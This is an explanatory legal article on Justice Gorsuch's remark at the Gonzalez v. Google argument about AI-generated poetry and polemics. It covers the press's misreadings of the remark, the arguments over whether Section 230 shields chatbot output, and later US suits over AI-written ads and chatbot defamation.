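# Justice Gorsuch's remark on AI-generated "poetry" and "polemics" and Section 230

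## What Justice Gorsuch said, and in what setting

Section 230 is a 1996 US federal law (47 U.S.C. 230) that shields online services from many lawsuits over material that other people post on them. The Supreme Court heard its first case about the law, *Gonzalez v. Google*, on 21 February 2023. A family who had lost a daughter in a terrorist attack argued that YouTube had aided the terrorists by recommending their videos. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry" and "generates polemics", and that such content "is not protected" under the law.

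The transcript shows that Gorsuch introduced the remark as his understanding of what the family's lawyer believed, then immediately asked the lawyer to assume it was right so that they could discuss YouTube. Three months later, the Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230. Journalists and commentators have nonetheless often quoted the remark as Gorsuch's opinion on AI chatbots, and sometimes as the law.

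### The law and its definitions

The main protection is in paragraph (c)(1). It forbids courts to treat an online service (in the statute's words, an "interactive computer service") or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone libels a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the author but not the forum. The paragraph does not protect anything the forum's own staff write. Courts have read it broadly since *Zeran v. America Online*. In that case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, a federal appeals court barred suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", including deciding whether to publish or remove a post.

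Under section 230(f)(2) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, an interactive computer service can be an information service, a system or an "access software provider", so long as it lets multiple users reach a server. Websites, platforms and search engines qualify. Paragraph (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. One company can be both. YouTube, for example, is a service when it hosts users' videos and a content provider when it posts its own announcements. The words "in part" mean that a service can lose protection for material it only helped to create.

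Gorsuch relied most on (f)(4), which defines an access software provider, one kind of interactive computer service. Such a provider supplies software or tools that do at least one of several listed things, such as filter or screen content, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or transmit, search, organize or translate it. None of the listed verbs means to write or compose, though a digest or a translation does put other people's material into new words.

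### What the family claimed

ISIS terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in 2015, among them Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American. As the Supreme Court's opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023) recounts, her parents and brothers sued Google, which owns YouTube, under a federal anti-terrorism statute that lets victims collect triple damages, including from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. A trial judge dismissed the suit. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal, holding that Section 230 barred most of the claims. The judges held that Section 230 did not bar the claims that Google had shared advertising money with ISIS, but that the family had failed to plead them adequately.

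The case had narrowed by the time of the Supreme Court argument. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published by Tech Policy Press, shows the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, telling Justice Sonia Sotomayor that he was no longer complaining that YouTube had left ISIS videos up. He objected to two ways of steering people towards them. One was the thumbnail, the small picture that invites a click, which he said YouTube had partly created. The other was "Up next", which plays further videos the viewer never asked for. He argued that a company that sends people material they didn't request has stopped acting as an interactive computer service.

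Schnapper also conceded to Justice Clarence Thomas that YouTube ran the same algorithm for ISIS videos as for cooking videos. This was awkward for him because the Ninth Circuit's opinion, as Gorsuch read it, protects a service that handles content with "neutral tools", meaning tools that treat all content alike. Howe (2023), in *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet*, reported that Thomas seemed surprisingly sympathetic to this test and that Gorsuch was sceptical. Schnapper answered that neutrality is irrelevant because Congress did not make it an element of the defence.

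### The exchange with Schnapper

Gorsuch took part by telephone because he was unwell, and his turn came after Justice Elena Kagan's. Schnapper had just told Kagan that Congress wrote the law "to protect chat rooms in 1996" and that companies seeking protection for newer practices should go back and ask Congress for it. The exchange that followed is on pages 48 to 51 of the official transcript, the Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023).

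Gorsuch began with (f)(4). He said that under the First Amendment, one might think of picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting as providing content, but this statute seemed to treat them as "something different" and to protect them. He asked whether Schnapper agreed. Schnapper said no and began to explain that (f)(4) did not apply to YouTube, but Gorsuch told him they would get to that and asked him to take the reading as given. According to the advocacy group Digital Liberty's *Justices Confused by Plaintiff’s Argument in Section 230 Case*, the reading matched one that the Cato Institute, Americans for Tax Reform and the R Street Institute had proposed in a joint brief.

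He then turned to (f)(3), which he described as carving out cases where a service becomes a content provider. He said this was "something different in my mind" from picking and choosing, and that it required a company to do more than search engines typically do. He asked Schnapper to take this premise as given too.

Gorsuch then turned to AI. He took Schnapper's argument to be that the Ninth Circuit's rule is wrong because AI can generate some forms of content even while following neutral rules. "I mean, artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said. "That would be content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." He concluded, "And that is not protected," and without waiting for a reply added, "Let's assume that's right, okay?" He wanted to discuss what this meant for YouTube's recommendations.

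Gorsuch used AI as a counterexample to the idea that a service is always protected if its tools are neutral. A program that wrote a polemic by applying the same rules to every request would be neutral, but only the service would have supplied the polemic. Section 230 covers only what someone else supplies, so neutrality cannot be the right test. One such case is enough for the argument, and Gorsuch did not explain which AI outputs Section 230 would cover.

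He then said the Court could hold that YouTube generates its own content when it tells a viewer what is "up next", or that this is "more like picking and choosing". Or it could say that the Ninth Circuit had overlooked the possibility that neutral tools could generate content, and send the case back. He asked, "What's wrong with that?"

Schnapper drew a laugh by answering that "it's not our theory", but that he would take it if the alternative was what Google's lawyer would be proposing. Gorsuch said he was asking whether the analysis of the statute was correct, not whether Schnapper would win at any cost. Schnapper then said yes, and that it came "close to something we set out in our brief". He said an algorithm could assemble a catalogue of ISIS videos much as an editor assembles a compilation, which copyright law treats as a work distinct from its parts. He argued that the catalogue would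 not be third-party content, so Section 230 would not cover it.

Schnapper finished his objection to (f)(4) when Justice Brett Kavanaugh took over the questioning. He pointed out that the definition in (f)(2) names three kinds of interactive computer service, and that the verbs in (f)(4) describe only one of them, the access software provider, whereas YouTube is an information service or a system. In 1996 people got online by signing up with companies such as CompuServe or Prodigy, which sent them software on diskettes, and that was the business Congress had in mind. Schnapper repeated the point in his closing minutes. If he is right, most websites are not protected merely because they engage in "picking and choosing", and the contrast central to Gorsuch's remark loses its basis in the text. Gorsuch, who had asked Schnapper to set the objection aside, never answered it.

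Gorsuch attributed the argument to Schnapper, who first disowned it and then partly adopted it. The word index in the Supreme Court transcript lists the first use of "artificial" on page 49, in Gorsuch's question, so Gorsuch, not Schnapper, brought AI into the case. The phrase "in my mind" also suggests that Gorsuch found the distinction between sorting and creating persuasive. But he summarized the argument and then asked others to assume it, so he did not commit himself to it.

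### The later exchanges

When Malcolm Stewart, the government's lawyer, argued next, Justice Thomas also treated the remark as a hypothetical, asking him to respond to "Justice Gorsuch's hypothetical" about AI. Stewart's reply addressed AI that ranks videos, not AI that writes. He said that even if a program decided which videos appeared in each user's queue, the choice would still be the platform's, because the people who upload videos do not direct them to particular viewers.

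Gorsuch raised AI again during his own turn questioning Stewart, and again he was paraphrasing, this time what he took to be the government's position. On that view, a service can pick, choose, analyze and digest content however it likes, with neutral tools or not, and keep its protection, but it has no protection for content it generates beyond those functions. As an example, he mentioned "content generated by neutral rules, for example, by artificial intelligence". He then asked whether this was a fair summary and, if not, what he was missing.

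Stewart said Gorsuch was missing that performing the functions listed in (f)(4) keeps a company within the definition of an interactive computer service but does not immunize the functions themselves. A jobs website that steered the better-paid listings to white applicants would be sorting third-party content, and its victims could still sue over the sorting. Stewart did not comment on the AI example.

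Gorsuch asked Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, whether picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting are protected, so that providing content must mean "something more than that". Blatt said this was "absolutely correct", because a company does not create information by sorting it. Gorsuch then asked whether a service could still be liable for some content. Blatt said not on this complaint, but when he asked whether it could be in the abstract, she answered, "Absolutely correct."

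Gorsuch gave three reasons for doubting the neutral tools test. First, the phrase doesn't appear in the statute. Second, "You can use algorithms as well as persons to generate content," he said, so a service that uses an algorithm may still be creating content. Third, he was not sure that any algorithm is neutral, because companies design most of them to maximize profit. Blatt replied that the Ninth Circuit had used the phrase in a sentence or two, almost to make fun of the complaint, and had never adopted it as a test.

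This passage is better evidence of what Gorsuch thinks than the poetry remark. He introduced the reasons with "I guess my problem with that is" and qualified the one about algorithms with "it seems to me". He was using them to challenge Blatt's argument, not to summarize it, and he did not ask anyone to assume anything. The statement is also narrower than the poetry remark. It commits him to the view that software can produce content of the service's own, and the exchange just before it suggests that a service can be liable for such content. He did not say that everything a chatbot produces is content of that kind. Blatt's concession was also limited. She agreed that services can be liable for some content, which nobody disputes, and she said nothing about generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video on request.

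### What the press made of it

ChatGPT was less than three months old, and reporters seized on the remark. The Washington Examiner made the boldest claim, in an article headlined *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. It opened by reporting that Gorsuch had declared that the law does not apply to ChatGPT and similar platforms, and that he had mentioned "software such as ChatGPT". Gorsuch did not mention any product, and the transcript's index has no entry for ChatGPT, only two for "chat", both referring to chat rooms. The Examiner's quotation included the words "Let's assume that's right", so a careful reader could have seen from the article itself that the headline was wrong.

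VentureBeat kept the same words and described the remark as a hypothetical, which is closer to the record. ZDNET's *ChatGPT's latest challenger* reported that Gorsuch suggested generative AI would not be eligible for protection. Both credited the story to Will Oremus of the Washington Post. Gizmodo's *Supreme Court Justices Admit They Don’t Know Much About Social Media* went further, reporting that Gorsuch "did not believe" chatbots such as ChatGPT should have protection, and ended the quotation at "not protected". The radio programme On the Media spliced several of his sentences into one, leaving out "As I take your argument" and the assumption. Lawfare was more cautious and called the remark a question about whether Section 230 applies to a model like ChatGPT, though the question Gorsuch put to Schnapper was about YouTube and a remand. Some reporters did not treat the remark as a story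 about AI. Sherman (2023), in *Supreme Court is skeptical of holding Google liable for terror attack*, wrote for the Associated Press that Gorsuch had suggested sending the case back, which was his point.

The shortened version was still in use in 2024, when Nover wrote in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, a GZERO Media article, that Gorsuch had "suggested" chatbots would not be protected. Nover ended the quotation at "And that is not protected," so readers cannot tell from it that an assumption came next.

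If the quotation stops at "picking, choosing", it sounds like a casual contrast between selecting things and making them, and AI plainly makes things. The full phrase is a list that Gorsuch took from (f)(4), and its last verb, "digesting", is the difficult one. A chatbot that condenses five web pages into a paragraph is arguably digesting content, which is protected on Gorsuch's reading, unlike writing a sonnet. His own examples, poetry and polemics, clearly go beyond digesting. Lawyers have since argued about whether ordinary chatbot answers are closer to the digest or to the sonnet.

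### How much the remark counts

A justice's question at oral argument does not bind anyone, including the justice who asks it. Justices ask questions to test a theory, expose a weakness or suggest a compromise to their colleagues, and the law comes from the opinion the Court later issues.

The Court issued an unsigned, three-page opinion on 18 May 2023. A companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, had settled the matter. In that case, which the Court heard the day after *Gonzalez*, relatives of a man who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter and other companies under the same anti-terrorism statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had already asked Schnapper whether the two complaints were materially the same ("Pretty much," he said) and whether losing *Taamneh* would make the Section 230 question unnecessary. He resisted the second point, saying his clients should have a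 chance to amend their complaint.

The Court ruled for Twitter. In a passage that Reason quoted, it said that deciding otherwise would make any communications provider liable for wrongdoers it knew about and failed to stop. Since the *Gonzalez* family's allegations were the same in substance, their complaint seemed to fail too, whatever Section 230 means. The justices therefore declined "to address the application of §230", vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. Gorsuch had asked for a remand so that the Ninth Circuit could reconsider its neutral tools test, but the Court told it to reconsider the complaint in light of *Taamneh*. The Supreme Court opinion does not mention neutral tools or AI. It cites the oral argument only at pages 58 and 163, where Schnapper was discussing his own complaint.

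Gorsuch has since joined one relevant opinion, a dissent by Justice Thomas. On 2 July 2024 the Court refused to hear *Doe v. Snap*, in which a man whose teacher had groomed him on Snapchat when he was 15 blamed the app's design. Thomas (2024) dissented from the refusal in *Doe v. Snap, Inc*, and the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 23-961* (2024), lists Gorsuch as joining him. Thomas wrote that the Court should decide whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for their own conduct, which it had not decided in *Gonzalez*, and warned that "there is danger in delay". He did not mention AI. The dissent has no binding force, like Thomas's earlier writings on Section 230, which the law professor Goldman called non-precedential in *Justice Thomas Hates on Section 230. Again*.

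The *Snap* dissent fits a little uneasily with what Gorsuch said in 2023. At the *Gonzalez* argument, he was untroubled by the idea that arranging other people's posts might count as a platform's own speech under the First Amendment and still be shielded under Section 230. The dissent objects to that combination, complaining that platforms claim users' posts as their own speech when they want constitutional protection, then disclaim them when someone sues. Reid, in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, traced the complaint to questions Gorsuch had asked after *Gonzalez*, in a case about state social media laws, and thought the reasoning confused. Gorsuch may have grown warier of the platforms, or he may just want the Court to take up the question. Either way, we can learn little from the dissent about machine-written text.

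The Court has continued to decline such cases. It turned away a petition against Meta in October 2025 (Reason, 2025) and one against Amazon that November (Robertson, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*, 2025). In May 2026, it refused to review a ruling in a suit against X (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026). In August 2026, Meta petitioned the justices to hold that Section 230 protects a service's decisions about how to publish third-party content (Meta, 2026).

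## The two positions on whether Section 230 covers AI output

Because Section 230 covers only third-party content, the dispute is over who supplies a chatbot's answer. Some lawyers say the company does, at least in part, because its software composes the answer. Others say the answer comes from the user who typed the request and the people who wrote the text the model learned from. They argue that the software only reworks this material, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. Both sides rely on the same few court decisions, above all one about a website for finding roommates.

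### The material contribution test

The statute does not define "development" of content. Read broadly, the word would cover a forum that corrects its users' spelling. In 2008 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a housing discrimination suit. The site had users pick answers from set menus, and its search and email systems limited the listings they saw by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect those systems. It did protect a blank box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some wrote discriminatory things, because the site had not asked for discriminatory content.

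Under the material contribution test, a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Making the content tidier or easier to find is not enough. In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* (The Volokh Conspiracy), law professor Eugene Volokh lists the Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits among the courts that have endorsed the test.

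The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes one case in which Section 230 applied and one in which it did not. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google result for his name wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Section 230 protected Google because its software's edits, which removed spaces and changed the font, did not make the result defamatory. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold confidential telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain. The site had not written the records, but it lost protection because it had paid for them intending to make them public, and making them public was unlawful.

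### The case that the company is a creator

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, wrote Section 230, and both think it does not cover chatbots. Cox told the Washington Post in March 2023 that a protected service must not have contributed to creating or developing the content. He said that when someone challenges what ChatGPT creates as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Wyden and Cox (2023) repeated the point in Fortune that September, writing that generative AI applications "by definition, create content". They relied on the words "even in part" and did not mention Gorsuch. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, so the argument depends on the statute's text.

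Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a fuller version the day after the *Gonzalez* argument. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) asked whether a language model "develops" content at least in part. He found it hard to imagine a court ruling that it doesn't when it drafts text on request or summarizes search results. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only point to existing sites. He allowed that Section 230 might still cover a model that only ranked results or highlighted passages in them.

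Perault also cited Gorsuch, writing that the justice "stated" that language models would likely not receive protection. But the passage Perault quotes includes "Let's assume that's right", so "stated" is too strong. The mistake doesn't weaken his reading of the statute, which doesn't depend on Gorsuch's remark.

Volokh answers the objection that a model takes all its words from other people by saying that human writers do too. Courts have protected bloggers who paste someone else's libel into a post, but a blogger who builds a new accusation out of single words copied from different pages would be liable as its author. Volokh adds that readers will attribute an AI program's statement to the program, and that protecting the company would leave the victim with nobody to sue. This last point seems to me the strongest, because the statute assumes that some other content provider exists, and there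 is none when a model invents a crime.

*Sorry Sydney*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, allows that the writers of the training text, the company and perhaps the user may all be co-creators of AI output. This concession does little to weaken its argument, because a co-creator is responsible "in part" for the output, which is enough to lose Section 230's protection.

The way companies train models also supports this position. They hire people to write sample answers and grade the model's attempts. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley observe in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that this makes a company look more like one producing speech for its own platform.

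### The case for protection

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest early case that Section 230 does cover AI output in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She wrote that Gorsuch had questioned whether the law applied to generative AI. In response, she argued that ChatGPT predicts a plausible continuation of the user's text from patterns in public writing, so it works like a search engine combined with autocomplete. Courts had protected both, search extracts in *O'Kroley* and autocomplete in another case, where the court reasoned that suggested search terms show only that other people have connected those words.

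Miers's second argument was that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a request, and that OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests. She compared ChatGPT to the blank text box on Roommates.com, a neutral tool that stays protected whatever people do with it. She accepted that a company would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers.

Gorsuch's counterexample weakens the neutral tools part of this argument but not the comparison with search engines, since he treated digesting content as protected. Miers could have accepted everything he said and still argued that most chatbot answers are digests.

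The comparison with the blank box is weaker, because the box displayed what the user had typed, whereas a chatbot returns paragraphs the user has never seen. Even so, when a reader pressed Miers in the comments, she said the argument about remixing other people's text "isn't the strongest" and that the best argument was that the user creates the content by asking for it. She left open what would happen once AI acted without a human prompt.

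Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), in *Authorbots*, argue more narrowly that Section 230 will protect ChatGPT's makers and hosts "in many cases". In their view, a company is probably at least partly responsible for a claim its model makes up, but most precedent treats restating a claim from the training data as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects. They also admit that OpenAI's use of human trainers might cost it that protection altogether. Their description of the technology, in which "GPTs regurgitate", dates from early 2023 and fits later models badly, but the distinction between inventing and restating does not depend on it.

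The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, makes a more cautious claim. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, it finds "a very real case" for covering AI output, again because courts protect search extracts, but does not claim that the case is certain to win. In its best example, a user tells ChatGPT to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason, then lifts a sentence from the reply and presents it as fact. R Street thinks it unfair to blame OpenAI for a statement that the user told ChatGPT to make up.

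Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, published in June 2023, called Miers's analysis persuasive. It also argued that two senators must believe AI companies have immunity, since they had introduced a bill to remove it. That doesn't follow, because legislators often write bills to settle doubts about what the law already says.

Much of the case for protection is about consequences. Miers warned that small developers could not survive the lawsuits and that hostile users could turn a chatbot into a "personal perpetual litigation machine" by baiting it. Perault agreed about the danger, although he thought the law offered no protection. He expected companies to restrict their products and startups to stay out of the market, and he suggested a temporary immunity of perhaps two years while researchers collected evidence. Louis Shaheen, a lawyer whose article appears in The Regulatory Review's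 *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), also wants the law to differ from how he reads it, but in the opposite direction. He concludes that the statute shields AI platforms, thinks this is harmful, and would make protection conditional on taking steps to prevent harm.

Henderson and colleagues point out that a company may be immune if it copies horrific material word for word, but may lose that immunity if it trains its model to rewrite or avoid such material. That would be an odd result, because Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services would not be punished for cleaning up what they carry.

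Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her mind about the law. She told Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing" rather than merely remixing third-party content. In her view, this makes the providers "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She has therefore dropped the comparison with search extracts. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them, and she wants a new kind of immunity for generative AI. Brown's article appeared in Reason, which had relied on Miers in 2023. Brown grants that Section 230 perhaps should not protect AI providers in most cases, and objects mainly to a blanket exclusion.

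### The Congressional Research Service and the scholars

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service set out both positions in December 2023 and endorsed neither. If a model's output contains a claim that appears nowhere in its training data, a court could treat the claim as new information from the provider. Under the reasoning of *Accusearch*, it could do the same when a model assembles existing facts into something new. A court that focused on the prompt and the training data could instead follow the search engine and autocomplete cases. The service expected the result to vary across products, uses of the same product, and even legal claims about the same answer.

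This seems right to me, and it is a better guide than either side's general rule. The service also handled the remark carefully, saying only that the question had "garnered comments at a Supreme Court oral argument". It linked to the transcript and attributed no view to Gorsuch.

The law reviews are less consistent. Henderson and colleagues quote the passage fully in a footnote, including "let's assume that's right, okay?" Yet in their main text, they write that a rule under which Section 230 never covers generative models is "seemingly favored by Justice Gorsuch". The footnote doesn't support that, because Gorsuch said nothing about models that quote or summarize. Gilchrist, in *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States*, a comment in the Wake Forest Law Review's online edition, makes the safer claim that the justices "posed questions" about using AI to generate content.

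### One builder, three answers

Suppose a forum post falsely says that a builder named Tom Hale keeps his customers' deposits, and a chatbot repeats the accusation to a user who asks about him. Defamation law generally treats a publisher who repeats a libel like the person who started it, so Hale may have a claim against the chatbot's owner unless Section 230 blocks it.

If the chatbot only quotes the post, it is picking and choosing, which Gorsuch took to be protected. The quotation would also be protected under the material contribution test, because the person who wrote the post supplied the accusation. Even Schnapper told Justice Kagan, according to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, that a search engine would not be liable for an extract calling John Doe a shoplifter, "because they didn't write that".

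Quotation is not always safe, though. Henderson and colleagues found a Google result that presented a list of things not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do. Every word came from the medical page, but Google's selection reversed the meaning. If the forum post had said "it is a lie that Hale keeps deposits" and the chatbot had quoted only the last three words, the chatbot's owner would have created the libel.

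Now suppose the chatbot summarizes: "One customer accuses Hale of keeping deposits." This is arguably digesting, which Gorsuch's reading protects. The material contribution test also favors protection, since the rewording adds nothing to the accusation. Bambauer and Surdeanu would protect it, and Volokh concedes in a footnote that an accurate summary "may still be immune". Perault would probably disagree, because he counts writing a summary of search results as developing text. He does not explain how the new wording would contribute to what is unlawful, though the test would require him to.

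The protection applies only if the summary is accurate. If the chatbot wrote that a court had convicted Hale of theft, that claim would be its own addition. Such additions were common in early AI search tools. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in a 2023 study, which Henderson and colleagues cite, that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences these tools generated.

Finally, the user asks for a comic poem about Hale, and the chatbot writes that he burned down a rival's workshop, which nobody has ever said. This is close to Gorsuch's example, and it goes beyond digesting content. It also fails the material contribution test, because the whole accusation came from the software. Bambauer and Surdeanu agree with Volokh about invented claims. A defender could reply that the user asked for the poem, but the user did not ask for it to accuse Hale of arson.

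Small changes to the example can make Gorsuch's wording and the material contribution test give different results. If the chatbot puts the forum post's accusation about deposits into rhyme, it has generated poetry, so Gorsuch's wording suggests no protection. But a court applying the material contribution test might protect the company because the accusation came from the post. The same is true if the user supplies the arson story and asks only for verses. The reverse happens with the false conviction, which looks like part of a digest but fails the material contribution test. Gorsuch's examples draw attention to the kind of writing, but the result usually depends on who supplied the harmful claim. Even taken at face value, his words leave the quotation and the accurate summary covered by Section 230.

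### Where the sides part

The two sides still disagree about who creates the output. In an essay described by The Regulatory Review, Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones point out that the law could attribute it to the tool, the user or the developer, and that each choice serves different values. Attributing it to the tool looks least promising under the present statute, which defines a content provider as a "person or entity", because a chatbot is not obviously either. Volokh's objection also applies, since nobody can collect damages from a program.

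They also disagree about how much the prompt matters. Opponents of protection can admit that it matters a good deal, because a company can share in creating content that a user also helped create. The prompt can protect the company only if the user supplied the unlawful part, as in the poem about a fire the user made up. A vague request for information about Hale would not be enough. Many real conversations will fall between these cases, with the user asking a leading question and the model embellishing its answer. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Brown quotes, has suggested that courts might treat the two as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

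The disagreement with the widest practical effect is over whether summarizing content counts as digesting it or creating it, because search engines now answer many questions with a summary. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes these tools as neither plain distributors nor full authors, because they decide what is relevant, combine several sources and write new text. A summary of one forum post is easy to trace to its source, but a paragraph drawn from twenty customer reviews may express a judgment that none of the reviewers made. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still treated AI summaries as an open question. It advised platforms to label AI output and keep records that could show the output came from what users had written.

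## What courts have done in lawsuits over chatbots

The clearest US ruling on whether Section 230 covers text written by generative AI, *Bouck v. Meta*, went against Meta. On 24 March 2026, a federal trial judge in California refused to dismiss claims over scam advertisements that the company's AI tools had allegedly helped to write. The ruling was preliminary and concerned an advertising tool, not a chatbot. As of December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided the question. In the best-known suits over chatbots, judges have ruled on other grounds.

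### Meta's advertising tools

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers talked them into buying shares in a Chinese education company. The shares became nearly worthless. The plaintiffs sued Meta, which owns all three services, for aiding the fraud and for negligence.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the opinion, by Chief Judge Richard Seeborg. The complaint described three tools Meta offers advertisers. One picks the images and layout likely to perform best, and another combines components the advertiser supplies. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The plaintiffs said the scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 versions of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist.

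Seeborg applied the material contribution test, asking whether Meta had helped to create the false statements that made the ads unlawful. He drew on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who instructed Advantage+ Creative to produce ads asking people if they were interested in 10% weekly returns. The tool did so, but also added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful, but Seeborg held that the complaint plausibly alleged otherwise.

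This was a hard case because the user supplied a fraudulent offer and the software embellished it. Seeborg treated the embellishments as false statements in their own right, but another judge might have said that the lie was the scammers' and that Meta's tool had only embellished it.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests a broader reading, in which Section 230 covers a model's output only where it repeats existing material word for word. Some of Seeborg's language supports this reading, but he was considering Meta's contribution to the fraud, so his reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to accurate summaries.

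Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 ruling from the same district. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman in advertisements for sham cryptocurrency investments. The judge in that case let the suit continue after finding a factual dispute over how far Meta's tools, some of them generative, had determined the ads' appearance.

On the same day as *Bouck*, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which arose from the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, but did not claim that its software had written them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had created the content. The two rulings roughly follow the distinction between sorting and generating that Gorsuch had described to Schnapper, though the published extracts from *Bouck* do not cite Gorsuch.

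On 11 June 2026 Seeborg nonetheless dismissed the *Bouck* suit under a 1998 federal law that bars many investor suits brought under state law. According to Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements, but that argument made theirs a suit over false statements that led them to buy shares, which is the kind the 1998 law forbids. In July another judge in the district agreed and found that the same law barred the claims in two similar suits. An appeal in *Bouck* would probably be decided on securities law, so a higher court may never review the March ruling. As a trial court decision, that ruling does not bind other judges.

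X fared better than Meta in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 case from the same district. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found that a platform does not lose Section 230's protection by using generative AI to moderate content. This is consistent with *Bouck*, because removing a user's post is a traditional editorial decision about third-party content, whatever technology is used.

### Chatbot cases decided on other grounds

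*Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia, was probably the first US defamation suit against a chatbot's maker to reach a full ruling. According to the website AI Standard of Care, ChatGPT had given a user a false report that radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding and embezzling from a nonprofit. The court at first let the case proceed, but in May 2025 it ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

In a later opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) sets out the court's grounds in Walters's case against OpenAI, all of which come from defamation law. The evidence showed that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that, in the circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have believed the accusation. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool despite knowing that it could make things up. The court found no evidence that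 anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further, at least for now, with a suit he filed against Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged harm, had not shown that anyone else received the statements, and had not shown "actual malice". Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. For the motion, Google assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory.

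On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments. Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is reasonably conceivable, and she applied that standard generously. Starbuck relied partly on the chatbot's statements about itself, including that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a program he called a habitual liar. Adams replied that she could not assume, before any evidence was presented, that the program's statements were always false. She also gave weight to notices that Google's legal department had received before the statements appeared.

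Neither Section 230 nor Gorsuch appears in her opinion. Google could still raise Section 230 later, but the facts Starbuck alleges would fit that defense poorly. He says the AI made up both the crimes and the sources it cited, which would leave no other content provider for Google to point to. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped that case, so it produced no ruling on Section 230.

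A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters, and his mother sued the company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the bot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had tried several defences but not Section 230, and took this as "kind of a recognition" by some companies that the defence probably doesn't work for chatbots.

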